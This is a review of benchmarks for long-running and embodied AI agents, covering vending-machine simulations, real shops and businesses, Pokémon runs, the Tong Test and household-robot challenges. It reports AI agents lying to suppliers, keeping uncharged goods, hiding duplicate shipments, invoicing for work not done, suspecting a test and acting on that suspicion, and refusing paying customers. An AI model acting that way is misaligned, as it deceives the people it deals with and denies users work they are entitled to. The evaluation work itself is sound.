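Researchers can avoid most of the problem of prior knowledge by inventing new games. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't. Each player gets five or ten attempts at a game, depending on its difficulty.

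Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. In this table, "best" is the highest score a player reached, averaged over the games, and "gain" is the average of the last two or three attempts minus the average of the first two or three:

| Player | Best | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
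| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, simple harness with full records | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, simple harness without memory | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

The last two rows compare Claude Opus 5 with and without its records, a comparison that AstronautBench lacks. The model improved over the attempts only when it had its records, so the improvement came from experience.

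All three agents in Claude Code or OpenCode beat the average of the top five students, and a typical student would have scored below that average. Li and colleagues emphasise that the top students reached higher scores than any agent, but they picked the best of more than 20 students in each game after seeing the scores.

After a disappointing attempt, the top three students set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. The agents were more likely than the students to repeat a strategy that partly worked. In a game about making gems, Claude Opus 5 failed several times to make a more valuable gem, concluded that it was impossible and went back to the recipes it knew. Something similar might explain why GPT-6.1 Sol stopped finding rumours in *Outer Wilds*, but nobody has tested this.

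Li and colleagues also changed the characters, objects or layout between attempts while keeping the hidden rules the same. Claude Opus 5's rate of improvement dropped slightly, from 4.1 to 3.5 points per attempt, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 4.9 to 2.2. Some agents had remembered where on a menu the right choice was and kept picking that position after the menu changed.

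## Tests of continuous operation over days and weeks

Several tests now leave an agent in charge of one business, or one long game, for days or weeks without a fresh start, so its mistakes can carry over from one day to the next. If a café manager forgets to order bread on Monday, there are no sandwiches on Tuesday, and a wrong price in the manager's notes will affect every order until somebody corrects it. In a game like *Outer Wilds*, by contrast, the world resets after each attempt, so a player loses at most one loop to a mistake.

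An agent that gets 99.9% of its actions right has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-action task without an error, but only about a 5% chance over 3,000 actions. Noticing and fixing mistakes therefore matters a great deal on a long run. The agent's notes can make this harder, because a month later a false entry looks the same as a true one. A long run also shows whether performance improves, holds steady or declines.

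An agent can also forget its earlier actions. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café that the AI safety start-up Andon Labs handed over to an agent based on Google's Gemini. The agent arranged electricity, permits and job adverts, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu. An Andon Labs employee blamed the limited context window, saying the agent forgot old orders once they dropped out of it.

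### A vending machine and $500

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, chose a business so simple that only its length should make it hard. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. A typical order goes like this:

1. The agent searches the web for popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers.
2. A language model writes their replies, using real information about each company.
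3. The goods reach the agent's storage a few days later. The agent tells a sub-agent, which stands in for a human worker, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash.
4. The simulation works out each day's sales from the prices, the range of products, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

A run ends after 2,000 messages, or once the agent has failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of its history, but it can store notes in three kinds of database. The agent's score is its final net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold goods.

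Each model had five runs. One person with no prior knowledge of the task also did it for five hours, using the same tools.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

The human baseline was a single run by one person, so it can't show how much human results vary. Still, the person thought they would be very unlikely ever to go bankrupt, while every model had runs that went badly wrong. The person wrote down suppliers' addresses and account numbers. Claude wrote long daily summaries and never reread them, although in its best run it worked out that sales rose at weekends, which the person missed.

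### The business that reported itself to the FBI

One of Claude's runs lasted only about 18 simulated days. The agent had ordered goods and received an expected delivery date. It treated the goods as delivered before they arrived, so the sub-agent couldn't stock the machine. Waiting for the delivery email would have solved the problem.

The agent concluded that the system had failed, wrote to executives who didn't exist and announced it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging $2 a day, the agent emailed the FBI to report an "automated cyber financial crime". Each time the harness prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead, sometimes in a mock legal notice.

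Other models misread deliveries in the same way but reacted differently. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its commands in ordinary sentences instead of issuing them. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on an old email, tried restocking again and made some sales.

Models often do worse as their context fills up, so Backlund and Petersson checked whether this explained the failures. For nine models, they compared the day when sales stopped with the day when the model's 30,000-token memory became full. The correlation was 0.167. Claude kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its memory was full. They concluded that growing input can't fully explain the failures.

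The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on a single model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, it rises to about 0.81. Even the higher correlation wouldn't prove that full memories cause failures, since a model that sends many messages per simulated day will both fill its memory and reach the end of its run in fewer days. Claude's 51 extra days are better evidence, and so is the delivery mistake, which checking the inventory again would have corrected.

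Almost none of this shows in the final score. The run with the FBI email appears to have produced Claude's lowest result, $476. That is higher than GPT-4o's average, even though GPT-4o sold hundreds of items and Claude sold none, because the run ended before fees used up much of the money. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark in which agents manage several vending sites, makes the same criticism of final outcomes and also tracks performance over time.

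### A simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* replaced the message limit with a full simulated year, which takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The agent again starts with $500, but is scored only on its final bank balance. It has better tools for notes and reminders, but the task is harder because suppliers may quote absurd prices or switch products after a deal, and even reliable ones can go out of business. Deliveries also arrive late, and customers demand refunds.

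These are some of the latest average balances:

| Model | Reported (2026) | Balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 |

The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Andon Labs gives a margin of about $1,074 either way for GPT-6 Astra, so the gap between the top two may be due to chance. The human score of $844 comes from a shorter task with different scoring, so it isn't comparable with these balances.

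In early 2025, every model on average stopped selling before the end of its run. Andon Labs reports that the best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices.

Some of the profit comes from dishonesty, which a bank balance doesn't reveal. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous supplier's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. A note like that can lead an agent to repeat one bad decision for the rest of the year. Lying isn't necessary for a high score, though, since GPT-6 Astra never lied and beat all three.

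Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th for a different reason. According to 新智元, the model recognised the test and recalled from the original paper that the simulation assigns each product a reference price, basic sales and a sensitivity to price. It then suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were test questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Contamination usually raises scores, but it may have lowered this one. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution explains only part of the poor result, since it also bargained weakly and had trouble with its memory.

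### Shops with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real goods. In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people did the physical work. It found unusual products that customers asked for, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run such a business.

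In one episode, the agent failed to learn from a mistake it could explain. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

In a second phase, newer Claude models mostly stopped losing money from week to week. However, Anthropic had also given them better tools for tracking stock and customers, and made them follow fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. Anthropic therefore did much of the learning that improved the business.

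Real customers also put more pressure on agents than simulated ones do. *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked a similar machine in their newsroom into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026, required agents to invent their own businesses and find their own customers. Benchmarks of paid work, by contrast, give the agent a client and a brief. Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each, and all 15 lost money.

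| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents weren't allowed to contact strangers to sell to them. They had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

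GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it spent so little. It also applied the 24-hour limit so strictly that it refused people who were ready to pay, including an actor who plays Santa and was free before the deadline. It filed 21 requests for human help. Andon Labs says the model calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), the company thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. But given the results, an agent that had done nothing would have won. The vending-machine tests don't have this flaw, because an idle agent there pays $2 a day until it goes bankrupt.

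Claude Fable 5.2 came closest to running a business. It took in $698, mainly from energy reports for building permits and funeral programmes printed the same day, but spent heavily on advertising. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its adverts bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly covering costs of about $1,710.

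Few people could start a profitable company in 77 hours either, and there was no human group for comparison. The trial is also too short to show much about endurance. Its results are still better than those of a similar earlier trial. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents with $300 each earned nothing in 72 hours. One invoiced strangers for $12,431 of work it hadn't done.

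Almost all of those agents also chose to sleep for most of the trial, one of them for over 40 hours without a break. The length of a run is therefore a poor measure of endurance without a record of what the agent did.

### Pokémon

The best-known long runs are publicly livestreamed games of *Pokémon*. The player trains creatures, wins eight badges and then beats a final set of opponents, which takes a person a few dozen hours. The same model can perform much better or worse depending on what its harness supplies.

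Anthropic began testing continuous operation in February 2025 by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet play *Pokémon Red*. The model received screenshots, pressed buttons and kept notes. It won three badges, whereas an earlier Claude model had failed to leave the starting house. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often misread the screenshots and, for example, tried to walk through a wall.

In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a nearly identical game, in a harness built by an independent developer. The harness read the game's memory and gave the model a text map showing which squares it could walk on. It also included helper agents for finding long routes and solving boulder puzzles. The first complete run took 813 hours, during which the developer kept changing the harness. A second run with a finished harness took 406.5 hours.

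OpenAI's models played *Pokémon Red* in a third harness, which another developer had built. o3 finished in 18,184 steps and GPT-5 in 6,470.

The three companies' models can't be reliably ranked by these results, partly because Gemini didn't have to recognise walls by sight, which was one of Claude's main difficulties. Hours also can't be converted into steps, because a step may include several button presses and models take different amounts of time to think. The dispute over the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 raised the same problem, although the games and scoring were identical in that case. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is much more informative because both used versions of the same harness.

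Gemini's run also showed how an agent's notes can mislead it. In the original game, the player gets past some thirsty guards by giving them a drink from a vending machine, but the remakes require tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original. Gemini apparently remembered the remakes and spent many hours looking for tea. Google's technical report on the model explains that a false belief in an agent's goals and summaries can take a very long time to remove, because the agent keeps rereading it.

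Finishing the game is strong evidence of endurance but weaker evidence of learning. The saved game preserves the player's badges and trained creatures even if the agent forgets how it got them. Losing a battle costs money but rarely undoes progress, so an agent that plays badly can still get far if it plays for long enough. The models' training data probably also included many guides to these games.

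### Endurance without learning

An agent can run for a year without getting any better at its job. In *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra's balance grew from $500 to $15,515, an average of $41 a day. An agent would end the year with about that balance whether it earned $41 every day or improved from $10 a day in the first half of the year to $72 a day in the second.

Rising earnings don't prove that the agent learned, because an agent with more cash can buy in bulk, and the weather and season also affect sales. An agent that has become a better negotiator may still earn less because its best supplier has closed.

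The simplest extra measurement is to repeat an early task late in the run. The simulator could save the whole business on day 10, including its cash, stock and unanswered emails, and reload it at the end of the year for a copy of the agent that has the year's notes. If the agent paid an average of $1.60 a can over several tries on day 10 and the later copy pays $1.20, the notes are the most likely reason for the saving, because the business, season and supplier are the same.

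The later copy might have only written down that supplier's lowest price, so a transfer test should use an unfamiliar supplier with the same limits on bargaining. If the copy still pays less than $1.60, it has learned something about negotiating. If it pays more, its notes are making it negotiate worse, and a growing bank balance could hide this for months.

One reply is that steady operation is valuable even without improvement. The owner of a vending machine mainly wants it kept full, and an agent that does this excellently from the start doesn't need to get better. A test that measured only improvement would give that agent no credit. It would also miss most of the progress since 2025, when misreading one delivery date could end a business. This reply seems right for many jobs, and a company choosing an agent should probably look at its worst run before its learning curve.

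Steady operation can also require some learning. When a trusted supplier closes, an agent that keeps emailing it will run out of stock. To keep earning $41 a day, the agent has to find a new supplier and remember who it is. If a copy of the agent had its notes wiped every month and earned less and less while the original's earnings held steady, the original would have been learning just fast enough to keep up with such changes.

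## Tests of learning in homes and other physical settings

The agents that ran vending machines were told of deliveries by email, and someone else did the physical work. A household robot has to find things out by acting, for example by opening cupboards until it finds a cup. Several benchmarks test agents in simulated homes, but most measure how well an agent does a chore rather than how quickly it learns one.

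### Does a learner need a body?

Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Tong Test* that researchers can properly assess abilities such as common sense only in an agent that has a body, simulated or real, and uses it to deal with objects and people.

One reason is that people learn about cause and effect by trying things. Someone who doesn't know what a switch does can flip it and see which light goes out. Peng and colleagues suggest that text can't fully replace this kind of exploration. They cite research comparing language models with children, which found the models of the time especially weak at causal reasoning.

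Actions in a home also have lasting effects. A robot that has put the milk away and closed the fridge sees the same closed door as before it started, so it has to remember what it did. Much of common sense is about physical and social situations. If a small child asks a household robot for sharp scissors to play with, the robot needs to know not to simply obey.

Exploration and lasting effects don't strictly require a body. In ARC-AGI-3, players also have to press keys to find out what each one does, and they can't get back a refuelling station they have wasted. The scissors example is harder to reproduce in an abstract game.

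The main objection to embodied tests is that an agent's trouble controlling its body can hide what it has learned. In *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), people and a trained agent had to clear paper balls from the floors of a simulated home. People always succeeded, but the agent succeeded only 60% of the time. It often hit furniture or got stuck in narrow spaces, and it struggled to get from room to room.

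Testers can partly deal with this by letting a person control the same body. In another of Sun and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot dog had to cross a crowded area without bumping into people or coming too close to them. It scored 92.7 out of 100 with a person controlling it and 43.1 with the better of two automatic planners. The robot's body was good enough for the task, so the low score was due to the planner. But this comparison doesn't separate poor learning from poor steering, since the person did both the learning and the steering.

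Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023) reports a different objection, raised by Ben Goertzel, who proposed the robot college student test. He considers the Tong Test a reasonable test of "human-capable AGI", but not of AGI in general. A system might learn mathematics or programming very quickly without knowing how to behave around a toddler.

Whether a test should include a body therefore depends on its purpose. Controlling a body is mostly a distraction in a test of general learning, but it is much of a household robot's job. Many benchmarks compromise by keeping the home setting and replacing motor control with commands such as "pick up the cup".

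### What the Tong Test proposes

"Tong" is the Chinese word for "general", as in artificial general intelligence. Peng and colleagues want tests to cover five characteristics:

- **Infinite tasks:** The agent can handle an unlimited range of tasks that nobody defined in advance.
- **Self-driven task generation:** It notices what needs doing without an instruction.
- **Value alignment:** Its choices reflect human needs and preferences, which it can learn from limited contact with people.
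- **Causal understanding:** It knows how physical and social rules limit what will work.
- **Embodiment:** It can take part in human life through a physical or virtual body.

The argument for infinite tasks is that if 100 tasks aren't enough to make a system general, 101 can't be either, and so on for any number. This is not very convincing, because the same reasoning would show that no number of grains of sand makes a heap. Peng and colleagues also accept that a practical test must use a finite sample of tasks.

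They define a task as a pair of sets of situations:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where φ = {s | fᵢ(s) = tᵢ for i = 1 to k}

Here, s is a state of the simulated world, each fᵢ measures one feature of it, and tᵢ is the value that feature must have. If the task is to fill a cup, the amount of water in the cup may be the only feature that matters. φ_initial then contains every state in which the cup is empty, and φ_target contains every state in which it is full. The furniture, lighting and people can vary, so a computer can generate any number of different scenes from one definition.

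The test covers five abilities (vision, language, reasoning, motor skills and learning), each with five levels based partly on infant development. Values also have five levels, from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. Cleaning a table, for example, might require level 2 in vision, level 3 in motor skills, level 3 in reasoning and level 2 in values. An agent's result is six numbers, the highest level it reached in each ability and in values.

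An agent that fails to clean the table could lack any of the four things the task requires, so the test also has to examine each dimension separately. The proposed platform would supply any ability a model lacks, such as movement. This would help address the objection about control, but the scores would then depend partly on the supplied software.

### A baby, a banknote and spilled coffee

Peng and colleagues give examples of what a household agent might come across, including a crying baby on the floor and a hundred-dollar bill lying near a spilled cup of coffee. A single test could combine them:

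1. The agent is in a living room, and nobody has told it to do anything.
2. A baby on the floor starts crying. Beside the baby are an overturned coffee cup and a hundred-dollar bill.
3. The agent has to notice all three and decide what needs doing first.
4. It should go to the baby, consider whether the coffee was hot enough to burn, and call a parent.
5. It then wipes up the coffee and puts the money somewhere safe, instead of throwing it away with the wet paper towels.

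The missing instruction matters because an agent that helps only when asked has not shown that it can find its own tasks. An agent could still pass by following a fixed rule to approach any crying baby. To check for this, the tester could rerun the scene with a parent already holding the baby.

So far this tests only what the agent knows and values. To test learning, the parent could explain that the baby always cries before a nap and needs five minutes alone, unless something is wrong. The next day the tester would run the scene twice, with and without the spilled coffee. An agent that had learned the lesson would wait when there was no spill and act at once when there was.

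The nearest existing test is probably the one in *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026). It has 550 simulated scenes in which an agent can reach its goal either politely or rudely. For example, it can cross the road at a crossing or walk straight through the traffic. The agent receives a goal, a picture of the scene and a list of possible actions, but not the social rule.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of scenes on average but followed the unstated rule in only 24.7%. They did better with a broad hint such as "traffic rules", and better still when told the exact rule. Gemini 3 Pro benefited more from a description of the relevant objects in the scene than from five general rules of behaviour taken from a large database. So the models seem to have failed mainly because they didn't notice that a rule applied, rather than because they didn't know it.

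NormAct still gives the agent a goal, so it doesn't test whether an agent would attend to a crying baby without being asked.

### What exists so far

Peng and colleagues described the Tong Test platform as a prototype. The simulator now exists, and Sun and colleagues report that it has 115 indoor scenes and an outdoor city. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*, used a simulated home to test 17 models on eight activities from early childhood. These are the best scores on each, out of 100:

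| Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a suitable gift | 69.06 | GPT-5 |
| Counting objects | 54.00 | o3 |
| Setting a table | 28.68 | GPT-5 |
| Tidying a room | 23.22 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Building with blocks | 12.50 | Doubao-1.5-vision-pro |
| Packing a suitcase | 12.38 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Doing a jigsaw puzzle | 8.00 | Grok 3 |
| Finding out what buttons do | 5.00 | Doubao-1.5-vision-pro |

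Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average, at 24.53. Poor motor control can't explain most of the shortfall, because the models moved and picked things up with simple commands. On most tasks they also received a list of the objects in view, with their positions. The button task comes closest to testing learning, since the agent has to press buttons and watch which door, fan or light responds. However, these models date from 2025 and had no separate memory system. The leading models of late 2026 do very well at working out unexplained controls in ARC-AGI-3, so they might do much better on the button task.

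Researchers have also made progress towards generating tasks without limit. *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with an agent wandering around an unfamiliar simulated home. Software turns the pictures and positions the agent collects into tasks, and carrying out some of those tasks produces material for more. The software also recombines tasks, for example by turning "find the red table" into "find the object in this picture". Two rounds in ten homes produced 87,876 tasks.

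However, many of these tasks are similar. The researchers measured the largest share of tasks that all differed sufficiently from one another. This share averaged 54% among first-round tasks with instructions written by GPT-4o, compared with 31% when GPT-4o worked without their method. The number of tasks therefore overstates how varied a test is.

The comparison with children is still mostly a plan. *General Testing*, the current website of BIGAI, the Beijing institute behind the test, relates agents' abilities to ages such as three to four and five to six, and promises direct comparisons with children. But its leaderboard for the eight home tasks has no children's scores. Zhang and colleagues assumed that people could do the tasks reliably, which is risky because children in the Animal-AI experiments did badly at some tasks that look easy to adults. The leaderboard for automatically generated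 tasks does have a human score, 74.74, compared with 67.70 for o3, but doesn't match it to an age.

BIGAI also lists tests of values and of whether agents set their own tasks. The crying baby example would require both, but the page that lists them has no leaderboard for either.

### Learning from simple chores

*EmbodiedCLBench*, released in October 2026, uses the same simulator to test whether practice on simple chores helps with harder ones. Each of its 168 basic tasks has two goals, such as turning off the light and opening the media cabinet before a film. Each of its 100 advanced tasks has four, such as turning off the bedroom lamp, opening the desk, shutting the bedside drawer and throwing away an old remote control.

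At each step, the agent sees a picture and chooses one of four actions, so it needs no motor control. Each goal takes three steps, which makes the shortest solution to an advanced task 12 steps long. The agent fails if it takes more than 15.

Before each advanced task, the agent practises on two related basic tasks. It then keeps either the full record of its practice or a short summary that it has written. These are the percentages of advanced tasks completed:

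| Harness and model | No practice | Full record | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-Agent, Qwen3.8-Flash | 8% | 44% | 33% |
| Hermes-Agent, GPT-5.6 Terra | 11% | 16% | 34% |
| OpenClaw, Qwen3.8-Flash | 5% | 35% | 38% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.6 Terra | 12% | 39% | 22% |
| Codex, Qwen3.8-Flash | 4% | 34% | 33% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Terra | 11% | 52% | 26% |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.8-Flash | 3% | 27% | 31% |
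| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Terra | 9% | 31% | 25% |

Practice helped every combination. Neither summaries nor full records worked better as memory overall, and the same model could do much better with a summary in one harness but with a full record in another.

It is less clear what the agents learned. In the two combinations tested, a single practice task raised success rates from 8–10% to 28–40%, but further practice, up to six tasks, brought no steady improvement. If the agents were building up household skills, a second and third task should have helped too.

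The simulator's own rules may explain this. To turn off a light, the agent has to look at it, walk to it and press the switch, in that order. Walking there before looking counts as an impossible action. Experience of real homes wouldn't suggest this rule, but one practice task is enough to reveal it, and it applies to every goal in the benchmark. With practice, the share of impossible actions fell by 13 to 20 percentage points in the harnesses with Qwen3.8-Flash. The agents did learn from experience, but part of what they learned was the test's conventions. A third group of agents that practised on unrelated chores would show how large that part was. If this group improved just as much, the benefit didn't come from practising related skills.

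*EmbodiedCLBench* aims to measure whether agents acquire, retain and transfer skills. Its score mainly measures transfer, because success on an advanced task requires reusing something from practice. The benchmark has no separate test of retention, so it can't detect forgetting.

### Long chores with plenty of practice

Unlike *EmbodiedCLBench*, Stanford's BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark requires the robot to control its own wheels, torso, arms and grippers, and its score doesn't measure learning. BEHAVIOR-1K defines 1,000 household activities based on what people say they need. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) used 100 of them, ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, in seven simulated houses.

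For each task, developers receive 200 demonstrations by people who operated the simulated robot by remote control. The demonstrations for all tasks total 1,950 hours, or about 19.5 hours per task. The robot must then do the same task from new starting arrangements, within 1.5 times the average human time.

Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by Q-score, the fraction of a task's goal conditions that the robot satisfies. A robot that had to put away five plates and put away only four would score 0.8, but the task wouldn't count as a full success.

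| Entry | Tasks in the challenge | Full success | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first place | 50 | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| 2026, second place | 100 | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| 2026, ninth place | 100 | 27.3% | 0.446 |

The 2025 figures come from the winning team, Robot Learning Collective. The second-place figures come from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) and are for hidden test arrangements. The ninth-place entry is also from Robot Learning Collective, and its scores are from the public submission.

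That team's results show how much the scores depend on practice. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report that they thought their 2025 model needed more training, so they spent most of their effort on training it for longer and more efficiently. On the 50 tasks that both years shared, its Q-score rose from 0.260 to 0.371, despite a stricter time limit. Performance did improve, but much of the gain came from more experience, so in Chollet's terms it doesn't show that the system had become a faster learner.

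Larchenko and colleagues also let GPT-6 Astra control the robot through software tools on 14 tasks. The model practised on training versions of each task, then started every test with a frozen copy of that practice session. Its average Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the team's trained robot model. The team chose these 14 tasks because Astra had done better on them in trials, so the gap would be smaller on a fair sample. Even so, the result shows that the robot's body wasn't what had limited its performance.

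He, Ye and colleagues also describe a system in which GPT-6 Astra used written knowledge drawn from the demonstrations. The system completed 37% of all 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. Preparation and testing averaged over 400 minutes per task, compared with about six minutes for the human demonstrations.

In both systems, what the model had learned stayed fixed during the test. Running Astra with and without its practice session would show how much the practice helped. The 900 BEHAVIOR-1K activities that the challenge leaves unused would also make a good test of learning. Testers could give a trained robot one, five or twenty demonstrations of an unfamiliar chore and see how quickly it improves.

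### A stranger's kitchen

The coffee test, inspired by Steve Wozniak's remark, requires a robot to make coffee in a home it has never seen. The 41.2% success rate in BEHAVIOR doesn't show that robots are almost halfway to passing this test, because the conditions are quite different. BEHAVIOR takes place in a simulator with only seven houses, and its robot has had 200 demonstrations of the exact task and doesn't have to talk to a householder. But many BEHAVIOR tasks are probably harder than making coffee, so a robot that scores low on cooking a meal might still make decent coffee.

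Tests on physical robots don't always produce a success rate. For example, in RoboArena, which He, Ye and colleagues mention, evaluators compare two robot control systems without knowing which is which. These comparisons produce a ranking, but even the top-ranked system may fail most of the time.

The standard for reliability is also high. If making coffee has eight stages, from finding the kitchen to carrying the cup to another room, a robot that gets each stage right 90% of the time will succeed in only about 43% of homes.

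A first visit would mainly show what the robot already knew. To test learning, the householder could invite it back a week later. Suppose the robot opened six cupboards on the first visit before finding the cups. If it learned where they were, it should go straight to that cupboard on the second visit, while a copy without any memory of the first visit would have to search again. Both copies have the same grip and eyesight, so clumsiness should slow them equally. The comparison works only if the robot is steady enough to finish the job, because the tester learns nothing about memory if both copies drop the cup.

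## Criticisms of benchmarks for general capability

A tester can control for a robot's clumsiness by comparing two copies with the same grip. Other problems are harder to avoid through test design because they affect almost any benchmark presented as a measure of general capability, whatever its tasks.

### A museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no benchmark can stand for a general ability such as "language understanding", because every dataset is finite and reflects its designers' choices. It compares such benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Adding tasks wouldn't make a benchmark general, just as adding rooms wouldn't make the museum complete.

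One of their examples is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of language tasks. Its designers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down largely for practical reasons, such as licensing problems and complicated formats. The resulting tasks barely covered negation, or how context changes what a speaker means. Even so, when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called this an important milestone toward general AI.

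Averaging scores adds another problem. Raji and colleagues quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. No one can tell from an average of the two scores whether the system is safe to use.

The best defense of finite benchmarks is that a sample can tell us a lot about the whole. If a program can generate billions of tasks, an agent's score on a few hundred random ones is a good estimate of its score on the rest. But this works only when there is a defined set to sample from, and nobody has a list of everything a person could learn. DeepMind's AdA, for example, did well on new tasks from the generator that produced its training tasks, but this is little evidence of how it would do on tasks that generator would never produce.

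The objection is a good one against claims of generality, but not against narrower claims. Raji and colleagues themselves support benchmarks for well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, such as analysing a system's errors or removing its parts one at a time, as the builders of the Schema harness did.

### From tasks to abilities

Raji and colleagues would expect the tasks in a real test of general ability to be chosen according to a theory of abilities. Hernández-Orallo argues in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* for evaluating abilities instead of tasks, because success at one task is a poor guide to what else a machine can do. After computers mastered chess, it took about 20 years and a completely different approach to master Go. Programs have also solved IQ-test problems without being able to do anything else.

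*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which Hernández-Orallo co-wrote, puts this idea into practice. It uses 18 scales, which cover abilities (such as logical reasoning), areas of knowledge, and two other sources of difficulty. Each question gets a rating on every scale, from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. Each AI system gets a level on the same scales, so researchers can directly compare a system's levels with a question's ratings.

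The paper gives a small example with four unnamed abilities. The names in this table are only for illustration:

| Ability | System's level | Level the task demands |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding other people | 1 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 4 |
| Knowledge of natural science | 4 | 1 |
| Spatial reasoning | 2 | 0 |

The system will probably fail because the task requires more logical reasoning than the system has. Its knowledge of science can't make up for this. Comparing averages would wrongly predict success, since the system's abilities average 2.25 and the task's requirements average only 1.25.

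A system's level on a scale is the demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B had a level of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test contained hundreds of copies of each of the hardest questions, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its level would still be 4.3 because the calculation treats each degree of difficulty separately.

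Volume is one of the two other sources of difficulty. Getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't require more mathematical ability. The same effect lowers scores on *Continual Learning Exam*, where one wrong item on a long checklist fails the whole level.

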